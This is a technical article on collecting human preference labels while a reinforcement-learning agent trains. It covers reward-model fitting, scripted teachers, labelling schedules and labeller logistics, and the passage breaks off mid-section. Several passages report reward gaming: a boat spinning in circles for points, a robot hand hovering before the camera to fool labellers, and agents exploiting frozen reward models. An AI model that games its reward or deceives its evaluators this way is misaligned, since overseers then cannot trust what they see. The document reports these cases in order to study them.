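# Collecting human preference labels while a reinforcement-learning agent trains: scheduling, blinding and labeller time

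## How an agent learns from people comparing clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program by asking people which of two short examples of its behaviour is better. Much of the research uses simulated robots and Atari video games, where the examples are video clips a second or two long. The same method, with written answers in place of clips, is a standard part of training language models. In many of the robot and game experiments, people answer while the program is still learning, so their choices in the first few minutes change the behaviour they compare half an hour later.

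### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment, such as a game or a physics simulation of a robot. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the environment and picks an action. Its rule for picking actions is called the policy and is usually a neural network. Traditionally, the environment also returns a reward after each action, which is a number computed by the reward function, a formula somebody wrote in advance. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. A run is one training process from start to finish. Each run has its own random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in the software. Two runs of the same method can end quite differently, so researchers like to average over several.

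Standard reinforcement learning depends on somebody being able to write the reward function. In Pong, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot meant to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task can lead to behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) cites a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent was supposed to finish the race, but it earned the most reward by spinning its boat in a circle, on fire and crashing into other boats.

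People could instead show the agent what to do, which works well for some tasks but helps little with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human's. They could also give the rewards themselves, moment by moment, but these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can sit through. People can often recognise good behaviour when they see it, however. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people compare two clips far more consistently than they score one clip on an absolute scale.

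### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues' best-known demonstration used the Hopper, a simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined by three powered hinges. The Farama Foundation, which publishes a standard software version, describes it as a two-dimensional, one-legged figure. Its usual task is to hop forward, but the researchers wanted it to do backflips.

The policy starts untrained, so the robot moves at random. The software cuts short clips of this movement (1.5 seconds each in the robot experiments) and shows them to a human labeller in pairs, called queries. The labeller picks the clip that looks more like a backflip, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared. The software stores each label with its clips but discards the pairs that the labeller couldn't compare.

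The software then fits a reward model to the stored labels. This neural network, separate from the policy, scores each time step based on what the agent observed and did. Fitting adjusts the network so that the clips people preferred get higher total scores than the clips they rejected. The agent then trains as it would with any other reward, using the reward model's scores. As its behaviour shifts towards whatever the model scores highly, the software cuts new clips from that behaviour and sends the labeller more queries.

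Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different samples of the labels, put their scores on a common scale and averaged them. To choose new pairs, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those for which the three networks' predictions of the person's answer differed most. They call this a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and in some of their tasks it made the results worse. The agent kept acting while people labelled clips and the software fitted the networks, though other schedules are possible.

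OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 900 queries and less than an hour of one person's time, while the agent gathered roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. The simulator ran much faster than real time. The labeller averaged at most four seconds per query. Each query showed two clips of 1.5 seconds, so 900 queries make 45 minutes of footage. The labeller therefore saw about one per cent of what the agent did, and the reward model had to stand in for a human opinion on the rest. By the end, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the movement.

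The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, a formula combining backward roll, height, joint motion and backward slide. It produced a backflip, but one that looked much less elegant than the backflip learned from human comparisons. This was an informal test, in which people judged a single behaviour by eye. The researchers also labelled the backflip clips themselves, and they knew exactly what their algorithm needed. For the benchmark tasks, such as plain forward hopping, contractors who knew neither the environments nor the method gave most of the labels.

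### From labels to a reward

Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how a person's choice depends on the scores. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into a scale. Add up the reward model's scores over every time step of the first clip and call the sum R₁; do the same for the second clip and call it R₂. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

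P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the first clip's scores sum to 2.0 and the second's to 1.0. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, the model predicts a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73% chance that the labeller picks the first clip. Sums of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the odds of one player beating another depending only on the gap between their Elo points. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, so Christiano and colleagues shift the scores to an average of zero and give them a fixed spread before the agent trains on them.

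The measure of how badly the predictions fit the labels is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ ln P(second preferred) ]

The sum runs over all stored queries, and the two μ's encode the label. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and a half each for a tie. In the example above, a labeller who picks the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.73. A labeller who picks the second adds 1.31. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the total loss. The unexpected answer has a larger effect on training, because its loss changes with the gap between the two clips' sums at a rate of 0.73, against 0.27 for the expected answer. A tie adds least when the two clips' sums are equal, so training on ties brings their scores closer together.

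As the gap between the sums grows, the formula's predicted chance that a labeller picks the clip with the lower sum shrinks towards zero. But labellers sometimes press the wrong key by accident, at much the same rate whether the choice is hard or obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, with either clip equally likely. The prediction becomes 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability, plus 0.05, which turns the 73% into 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

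The difference is small there but large when the two sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, one contrary label would add about 10 to the loss under the plain formula, enough for a single mistake to change the network a lot. With the allowance, it adds about 3. The 10% is a modelling assumption, not a measured error rate.

The other assumption, that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, is more doubtful. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) call it the most common choice, but cite earlier experiments in which a model based on regret fitted people's answers better. Regret measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. An agent that starts its clip right beside the goal may collect plenty of reward while playing badly, and the sum would rank it above an agent that plays perfectly from far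 away but collects little. Regret would reverse that ranking. Summing has stayed popular because it is simpler to learn from and so much other work builds on it. *PrefO2O*, a robot-learning paper from October 2026, still uses the same formula and loss.

### Scripted teachers and online labelling

Most published tests of these methods involve few people or none. Researchers take a task that already has a reward function, hide that function from the agent, and have a program called a scripted teacher use it to answer the queries. The simplest scripted teacher always picks the clip with more true reward. It answers instantly and costs nothing, and the experimenter can use the true reward to measure exactly how well the trained agent does.

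People don't answer like that. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses scripted teachers with deliberate faults. One reverses a tenth of its answers, another gives extra weight to the end of the clip, and others declare a tie when the rewards are close or skip the query when they are low. The two learning methods tested did fairly well when the labels were correct and often poorly when some were wrong. These faults may still differ from the ways people depart from a perfect teacher. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found high rates of disagreement between people and scripted teachers on every task it checked. In one maze task, people considered which way the agent was heading, which the scripted teacher ignored.

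Christiano and colleagues trained agents with both human and scripted labels. On most of their Atari games, human labels did about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse, and scripted labels often achieved the same results with 40% fewer queries. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn. A scripted teacher is therefore useful for debugging a method, but it may not predict how well the method will work with human labels.

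When people do take over, they usually label online, which means they compare clips of the current agent during its training, and later queries depend on their earlier answers. The alternative is to collect all the labels beforehand from a fixed stock of clips. Online labelling allows the reward model to be trained on behaviour that did not exist when training began, but it requires people to answer queries repeatedly. *SPLC* (2026), a paper on robots that move through crowds, gives the burden this puts on people as one of its reasons for generating labels automatically.

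*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the 2017 loop but makes two changes. Before anyone labels anything, the agent explores and is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show varied behaviour worth comparing. PEBBLE also rescores all the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes. This lets the agent keep learning from old data and reduced the number of queries needed for the Hopper backflip to 50, with the researchers again doing the labelling.

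*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds on PEBBLE to cope with labellers who make mistakes. It leaves out labels that look very improbable under the current reward model and reverses the most improbable ones. It also trains the reward model during the exploration phase, so that the model has a sensible starting point when the first real labels arrive.

### The people are part of the experiment

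Unlike a scripted teacher, which is always available and always answers by the same rule, a person can label only when their schedule allows. In the 2017 experiments, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule while training the Hopper to hop, and the agent's learning curve was visibly irregular. Each task had only one run with human labels, so the irregularity could not be averaged out across runs. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that contractors' uneven pace on the Atari games had concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game, leaving the reward model with little information about the rest.

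What labellers know and can see matters as much. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the labellers. The researchers had to add thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to label backflips, telling them only the goal, and nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward. Some of that disagreement must be error, and some may be taste, since a formula can't settle which backflip looks better.

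People can answer differently when they know what their answers will be used for. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play a bargaining game over small sums of money and told some of them that their choices would train an AI system. Those players held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money, according to a summary by WashU, the researchers' university. The size of the effect may not carry over to a task as different as judging a robot's gait, but a labeller in an online experiment also knows that they are teaching a machine.

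Time also affects who does the labelling and which tasks get studied. One of the researchers provided the labels for two of the robot tasks in 2017 because time was short. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their method on anyone but the authors. To limit what they asked of the 16 participants in their own study, they picked one task that an agent can learn from 40 queries and another that takes 48. Each trial still took between an hour and an hour and a half.

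## Deciding whether people must label during training

There are three ways to get labels for a preference-learning experiment. People can answer queries while the agent trains. They can also label a fixed set of clips beforehand, which lets them work when it suits them and lets the experimenter train any number of agents on the same labels. If the task has a reward function, a scripted teacher can provide the labels instead. Live human labelling is the hardest to organise, and the classic argument for it is a 2017 experiment in which agents did badly without labels collected later in training.

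### When all the labels come at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. In one test, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training. A scripted teacher supplied 700 labels per run on the simulated robots and 5,000 on the Atari games, where the full method received 5,500. The researchers averaged results over five runs for each robot task and three for each game.

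The agents with only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The cause is that the labelled clips don't match the agent's later behaviour. In Pong an untrained agent loses far more points than it wins, so labels on early clips probably teach the reward model a lot about missing the ball and little about getting it past the opponent. Once the policy improves, it reaches situations that appear in none of the labelled clips. The reward model still scores these situations, but no label has corrected those scores, and training steers the policy towards whatever scores highly. The scripted teacher answered perfectly, so human error played no part.

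The Pong test is harsh on advance labelling, however, because all the clips came from a beginner. A stock that mixes skilled and clumsy behaviour would cover much more. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), a theoretical paper, also finds that the coverage of stored data limits what can be learned from it. An experimenter with a varied stock of clips therefore has less reason to worry about the Pong result than one starting from nothing.

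### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Labels collected live might still be useful afterwards if the finished reward model could be used to train other agents. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded play, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them collected before the main training and the rest spread through it. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the best run, so that no new labels could change it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

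The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. With live labelling, such behaviour soon appears in new clips, and the labels correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues also saw some temporary drops of this kind during live labelling, but they saw persistent drops only with the frozen model.

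In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with scripted labels on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting they trained ten reward models, and then five new agents on each model. When the original agents trained for longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

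In the 8-million-step runs, most of the labelled clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model then had too few examples of poor running to guide an untrained agent. Pong had the reverse problem, as the labels covered only an untrained agent's play. The failure also depends on how the reward model is built, since averaging five reward networks eliminated it in a simple two-room world.

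Someone who needs only the trained policy can ignore this and discard the reward model, but anyone who plans to reuse the reward model should first train a new agent on it. The result is also a reason not to reuse one method's labels for another, which makes methods harder to compare.

### What live labelling costs

The best-documented account of the drawbacks is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on choices made by hired labellers. The labellers judged text from the current model throughout training in the online version, and only text from the original model in the offline version.

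The two versions performed about equally at continuing stories. When each was trained on 5,000 labels, human judges split 50–50 on which continuations were happier, and 52–48 in favour of online labelling on which were more vivid. For summarising, where each version was trained on 60,000 labels, the judges preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its results table.) Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the story tasks may have needed very little data.

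The summarising result is uncertain because, in the same set of comparisons, the online Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More labels should not make a model worse, so chance differences between runs may be about as large as the advantage of online labelling. The researchers say that repeating runs with people was expensive, and that the gap on an automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise.

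They were more definite about the practical problems. Collecting labels, fitting the reward model and training the policy ran as one system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run, and they often had to switch back to offline training to find it. Checking the labellers was even harder. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

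They missed the problem of copying. Some labellers seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. In another run, a coding error reversed the reward while the researchers slept. By the end of training, the model was producing only sexually explicit text, which labellers had been told to rate very low. The researchers suggest giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the line.

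### Labelling in rounds

Ziegler and colleagues recommended a compromise in which people label a batch of the current model's output, then the software fits a reward model to the labels, freezes it, and trains the policy against it. People then label a fresh batch from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. Labellers don't have to answer quickly, and the researchers can check each batch before using it.

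OpenAI adopted this approach for its next summarising project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent labellers large batches and retrained on all the data collected so far. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This agreement can't be attributed to the batches alone, because the team had also begun training its labellers closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room.

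Repeated rounds of labelling also seem to improve the model, though the evidence is incomplete. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers clearly preferred a model trained with repeated rounds of fresh labels to one trained on a fixed set, but the model with fresh labels also had about 20% more data and better training settings. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the developers of a commercial chat model add a new batch of labels at each iteration. Each batch improved the reward model's predictions on that batch but did little for its predictions on earlier ones, which suggests that old labels don't fully cover a new model's output. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify a small set of comparisons over several rounds and language models label many more, which saves human effort.

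The most direct recent comparison of schedules comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters in several ways:

- **Offline:** all the answers concern the original model's output.
- **Periodic:** the software collects 400 batches of 64 answers, or 25,600 in all, and then retrains the reward model and policy before collecting more.
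- **Online:** the reward model and policy change after every 64 answers.
- **Online with exploration:** as above, but the software also picks the pairs about which the reward model is most uncertain.

Every alternative did much better than offline training. The version with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match offline training with 200,000. Part of that gain comes from choosing better pairs, and part from a small change to the training rule. Without that change, online training eventually collapsed.

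A larger model trained on real human choices stood in for people in this experiment and also judged the results. Its answers were instant and never careless, so the experiment left out the problems that made Ziegler and colleagues give up live labelling. It is good evidence that labels on fresh output are more useful, but it doesn't show whether the gain would hold with hurried human answers.

An automatic judge can also make online training worse. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting its own reward model. In both versions, a fixed, separately trained reward model picked the better responses. The offline version rose about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while the online version never moved more than 0.2 from it. The paper attributes this to the online model continually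 adapting to the judge's biases. New clips therefore help only if the judge can detect what is wrong with them.

People can label during training without staying at the computer the whole time. Robot and game experiments often already collect labels in something close to rounds. Ibarz and colleagues' human labellers answered a set of queries about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps in each six-hour interval.

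### What a scripted teacher can imitate

If the task has a reward function, the experimenter can try all these schedules without involving anybody. Lee and colleagues made each of B-Pref's faulty teachers differ from the perfect one, or oracle, in a single way:

| Teacher | How it answers | Human habit it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more total reward | None |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with odds set by the Bradley–Terry formula | Inconsistency, especially on close pairs |
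| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the oracle's answers | Pressing the wrong key |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips' totals fall below a threshold | Refusing to choose between two failures |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Seeing no real difference |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it | Remembering the end of a clip best |

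The myopic teacher weights the end of a clip heavily. A step ten places before the end counts 35% as much as the last step, and the first step of a 50-step clip counts less than 1% as much.

Lee and colleagues divided each agent's score by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and summarised ten runs per condition. On a hard four-legged walking task, the simulated teacher that could skip a query and the one that could rate two clips as equal both produced better agents than the oracle teacher, which always had to choose. Forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips may do more harm than good, which is a reason to give human labellers the same options.

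These simulated teachers leave out a lot about how people label. They read the reward directly from the simulator, whereas a person has to work out what is happening in a short video. They don't get tired, and the mistake teacher is as likely to mislabel an obvious pair as a close one. Most importantly, every teacher uses the same reward function that the experimenter uses to grade the agent, so none of them can represent a person who wants something different.

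Later work fills some of these gaps. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users who give different weights to three features of the robot's behaviour, and corrupts 16% or 28% of their labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites disagreement of around 25% between human labellers, so the 28% rate may be more realistic than B-Pref's 10%, although two people can disagree without either making a mistake.

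### How human labels compare

On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones. Human labels did better than scripted ones on the Ant task. On the other tasks they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, so a person might have to answer up to twice as many queries for the same result.

Scripted labels generally worked better than human labels on Atari, but the results varied widely between games. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Human labels did better in Enduro, a racing game in which an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car. The labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from. Each game had only one human-labelled run, so some of these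 differences may be due to chance.

Ibarz and colleagues found that human and synthetic labels worked about equally well in most games. Human labels were better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The labellers made mistakes on 5–10% of queries, and simulations suggested that this error rate would seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

Much of the remaining difference came from what the labellers wanted. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Training with a scripted teacher that had a 10% error rate would not have revealed either outcome.

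Recent tests on stored clips gave similarly mixed results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones across seven robot datasets. The whole gap comes from two datasets for the Walker robot. On one, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, which the paper calls a slight drop. Scores on the other five datasets changed little. Two different tasks have the same scripted score and spread in the results table, so one entry may be a copying error. Because the labels already existed, the researchers could train five agents per dataset, which is rarely possible with live labelling.

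Human labels look much worse in other datasets. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that they contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases on one robot-hand dataset and 55% on another. Testing with a scripted teacher that makes a few random errors would not prepare anyone for this much disagreement.

Readers of published work should also check what the human labellers could see. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true total reward shown above it, as a guide for close pairs. The volunteers sometimes overruled the number, but their labels were less independent of the reward function than ordinary human labels are.

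### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can compare clips using a written description of the task. Unlike a scripted teacher, it needs no reward function. *VLP* (2025) trained one to label robot-manipulation videos, and used 100 labels per task to train agents on stored data. With two of the learning methods tested, the agents did about as well as those trained on scripted labels, and sometimes better. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also uses vision-language models in place of people. The models can report no preference, and the paper discusses a training loss that is less affected by wrong labels.

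VLP compares against scripted labels, so it shows that a model can approximate a known reward function, but it doesn't test whether the model would prefer the same backflips as a person. The CroCo result is also a reason for caution about using a fixed model as the judge throughout a long run, since the agent has time to find behaviours that the model misjudges.

### A rule for choosing

The first step should be to test both the schedule and the learning method with a scripted teacher, which answers queries using the task's reward function. Several agents should be trained with all the queries asked beforehand, on the clips that people would see, and several more with the same number of queries spread through training. The test should also include a scripted teacher that makes mistakes. If the real task has no reward function, a similar task that has one will do.

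If the two groups of agents do about equally well, it is better to collect the human labels beforehand, because labellers can then work at their own pace and the same answers can support repeated runs. If the agents with early labels fall behind, people need to see later behaviour, and a few widely spaced sessions are the next thing to try. More sessions are worth adding only if the scripted runs show a clear benefit. Continuous live labelling makes sense when training is short enough for someone to sit through, as with the backflip, or when the study is about the interaction between person and agent.

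A paper that claims its method works with people still needs human labels in the final experiment, however well the scripted runs went.

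## Fitting labelling into the training run

In asynchronous labelling, the agent keeps training while people answer queries, and the reward model takes in labels as they arrive. In pause-and-wait labelling, training stops until the labeller has finished a batch of queries. Christiano and colleagues used the asynchronous schedule in 2017. PEBBLE, the 2021 method from Lee and colleagues, and its successor RIME both use pause-and-wait labelling. The schedule affects which behaviour people see and how old their labels are when the agent learns from them.

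### Labelling while the agent trains

Christiano and colleagues ran the steps of the backflip loop as three parallel processes, none of which waited for another to finish. One trained the agent with the latest reward model, one sent out queries made from clips of the agent's recorded behaviour, and one fitted the reward model to the labels.

A reward model with no labels gives arbitrary scores, so people began by comparing clips of an untrained policy. These comparisons supplied 175 of the 700 labels on the simulated robots and 500 of the 5,500 on Atari. On Atari, the software also made 200 passes through these labels before the agent began to train. The researchers wanted to keep the agent from learning a bad policy from meaningless scores and never recovering. For example, an agent that learned to stand still would produce only clips of itself standing still, and labels on those clips would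 do little to improve the reward model.

From then on, the Atari reward model trained continuously on the latest 3,000 labels. It processed about one label for every ten of the agent's time steps, so a full pass took roughly 30,000 steps. Because of the 3,000-label limit, 100 new labels arriving near the end made up just over 3% of the training data instead of less than 2%.

The reward changes throughout training, but many learning algorithms are designed for a fixed one. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had already worked with changing rewards. The ones they used update the policy from recent experience and then discard that experience, so outdated reward scores soon drop out of training. In the robot tasks, they also adjusted a bonus for varied actions, because their algorithm might otherwise explore too little while the reward was still changing.

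### A label rate that falls over time

The 2017 schedule asks for labels quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The early labels give the agent a usable reward model, and the later ones correct it as the agent reaches new situations. After T frames of training, the label rate is proportional to

- **Simulated robots:** 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)
- **Atari games:** 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

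Both formulas equal 1 at the start. The robot rate falls to a half after 2 million frames and a third after 4 million. The Atari rate takes 5 million frames to halve and falls to an eleventh after 50 million. Late in training, doubling T roughly halves the rate.

On Atari, 5,000 labels remained after the first 500. Suppose that a run lasts 50 million frames and the rate falls smoothly. The number of labels collected by frame T is then proportional to the area under the rate curve:

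labels by frame T = 5,000 × ln(1 + T/5,000,000) / ln(11)

Half of the labels have arrived by 11.6 million frames, less than a quarter of the way through the run. At that point, 1 + T/5,000,000 equals the square root of 11, or about 3.32.

| Frames (millions) | Labels on the falling schedule | Labels at an even rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 2,291 | 1,000 |
| 10–20 | 1,065 | 1,000 |
| 20–30 | 702 | 1,000 |
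| 30–40 | 524 | 1,000 |
| 40–50 | 418 | 1,000 |

The real schedule was slightly different, because the software lowered the rate only once every 5 million frames. If each block used the rate from its first frame, half the labels would have arrived by about 9.6 million frames. The run length is also ambiguous, because Christiano and colleagues give it as 50 million "timesteps" and their agent chose an action only once every four frames. If a timestep means one action, a run lasted 200 million frames and half the labels arrived in the first 27 million. On any of these readings, people did most of their labelling early in the run.

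The falling rate also determines which labels the 3,000-label limit discards. In the 50-million-frame case, the store fills up at 11.6 million frames, and each new label then replaces the oldest. The last labels on the untrained policy disappear at about 16 million frames. By the end of the run, the oldest label still in use dates from about 8 million frames, so the reward model no longer trains on a beginner's play. That suits the agent in training, but it is another reason to test a reward model before using it to train a new agent from scratch.

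Early clips can be the hardest to judge, which is a drawback of labelling heavily at the start. PEBBLE's exploration phase is meant to reduce this problem. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists the stage of training among the factors that may affect the quality of people's answers. If labellers skip most of the first clips or call them ties, it makes sense to save part of the label budget for later.

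### Stopping training for each session

PEBBLE's schedule has two settings: K, the number of training steps between sessions, and M, the number of queries in a session. In outline, it works like this:

```
let the agent explore without labels, and store its experience
start with an empty set of labels

repeat until training ends:
    if K steps have passed since the last session
       (or this is the first) and queries remain in the budget:
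        pause training
        choose M pairs of clips from the stored experience
        wait until a person has answered all M queries
        add the answers to the set of labels, except skipped ones
        refit the reward model to the labels
        rescore all stored experience with the new reward model
        resume training

    take one step in the environment with the current policy
    store the step with the reward model's score
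    update the policy on a random sample of stored experience
```

In Cheng and colleagues' human experiments with RIME, the training program saved each clip as an animated GIF and then paused. A person looked at the pairs and entered their preferences, and the program refitted the reward model and carried on. Five students each labelled backflips in sessions of ten queries, up to 100 for each method. The researchers ran RIME and PEBBLE together and mixed their queries, so the students didn't know which method had produced a clip.

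Rescoring is necessary because PEBBLE keeps the agent's old experience and repeatedly trains on random samples of it. Each step is stored with the score the reward model gave it at the time. Suppose an early reward model scored a fall at 0.6, and after the next session the new model scores the same fall at −0.4. Without rescoring, the agent would train on both numbers. Lee and colleagues tested this on a four-legged walking robot with 1,400 scripted labels and ten runs per version. Rescoring alone improved performance a lot, and adding the exploration phase improved it further.

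Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, instead stored the agent's experience without scores and had the current reward model score each sample just before the agent trained on it. With either method, the agent never trains on an outdated score. PEBBLE calculates the scores once per session, whereas Hejna and Sadigh's software calculates one every time the agent trains on a sample.

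### Refitting the reward model

PEBBLE continues training its existing reward model on random samples from all the labels collected so far. Hejna and Sadigh first train their reward model on comparisons from other tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one with few labels. After each labelling session, they restore these pretrained weights and refit the model to all the labels for the new task. In their tests with scripted labels, this generally worked better than continuing from the latest weights. The advantage may depend on the pretraining, so with an ordinary reward model it makes sense to try both methods on scripted labels.

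The software also needs a rule for when to stop fitting the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh trained until the model matched 95% of the labels, and they report that PEBBLE's published code used 97%. These are reasonable targets for a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes, but human labels contain errors, and a model that matches nearly all of them has probably learned some of the errors. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues held about 37% of the labels out of training for each of their three reward networks. They adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. A much higher loss on the held-out labels would suggest that the network was memorising answers.

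Reward errors can grow once the agent trains on them. Agents like PEBBLE's use a second network to estimate the total reward that will follow an action, weighting each step by a factor γ relative to the one before. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores are wrong by at most δ on average, these estimates can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ). PEBBLE sets γ to 0.99, so in the worst case the error becomes a hundred times larger. A poor fit can do a lot of damage this way before the next labelling session corrects it.

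Performance can also fall when the agent first switches from exploring to maximising the learned reward. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration phase but resets the network that estimates future reward. Cheng and colleagues saw a marked drop at this point in two walking tasks with 30% wrong labels. RIME keeps that network and starts with a partly trained reward model, which made the drop smaller and the recovery faster. A dip just after the first session may therefore come from the method rather than the labeller.

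### What goes wrong

With asynchronous labelling, the agent's training depends on how quickly people work, and their workload is very uneven because the scheduled label rate falls during the run. An Atari run in 2017 took about a day. If the agent trained at a constant speed for 24 hours, the 50-million-frame schedule would need about 730 labels in the first hour and 80 in the last. At four seconds per query, labelling would take 49 minutes of the first hour and just over five minutes of the last.

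The contractors in the 2017 experiments booked slots in a spreadsheet. They could start up to 10 minutes early or late on the robot tasks, and up to 30 minutes on Atari. Christiano and colleagues say the labels only approximately followed the planned rate because contractors worked at uneven speeds. One contractor's departure from the schedule caused the irregular Hopper curve described earlier.

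When a labeller is late, the agent keeps training on the old reward model and may get better at exploiting its mistakes. If the labeller then answers 300 queries in a row, all the clips may come from a short stretch of training and show much the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues suspected this kind of bunching in their Atari runs. The final label count wouldn't reveal it, since the total would be 5,500 whether the labels were bunched or evenly spread.

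Labellers can also be too fast. The 2017 server sometimes ran out of clips and showed an error message. Contractors were told in their instructions that this was normal, and to wait a minute and refresh the page. If they had no clips for more than a couple of minutes, they were told to message one of the researchers.

The clips may also be out of date. If 200 queries sit in a queue overnight while the agent trains, the labeller will be judging an old version of the policy in the morning. The answers will still be correct, but they may have little bearing on what the agent does now. Stopping training keeps the queue from going stale but doesn't guarantee recent clips. RIME, for example, draws its queries from stored experience, which may include behaviour from much earlier in the run. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) offers a sampling option that favours recent behaviour for this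 reason. Some older clips are still worth including if the reward model will be reused.

These problems are easier to find if the software records, for every query, the training step at which the agent produced the clip, the step at which the person answered, and the step at which the reward model first used the label. The difference between the first and last of these steps gives the age of each label. A plot of labels against training steps will show gaps and bunching. If the agent's performance changes suddenly, the experimenter can check whether labels had stopped arriving or a new reward model had just come into use. A published experiment should report the schedule people actually followed, which may differ from the planned one.

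### Session size and spacing

Pause-and-wait experiments have used very different sessions, partly because a scripted teacher never gets tired:

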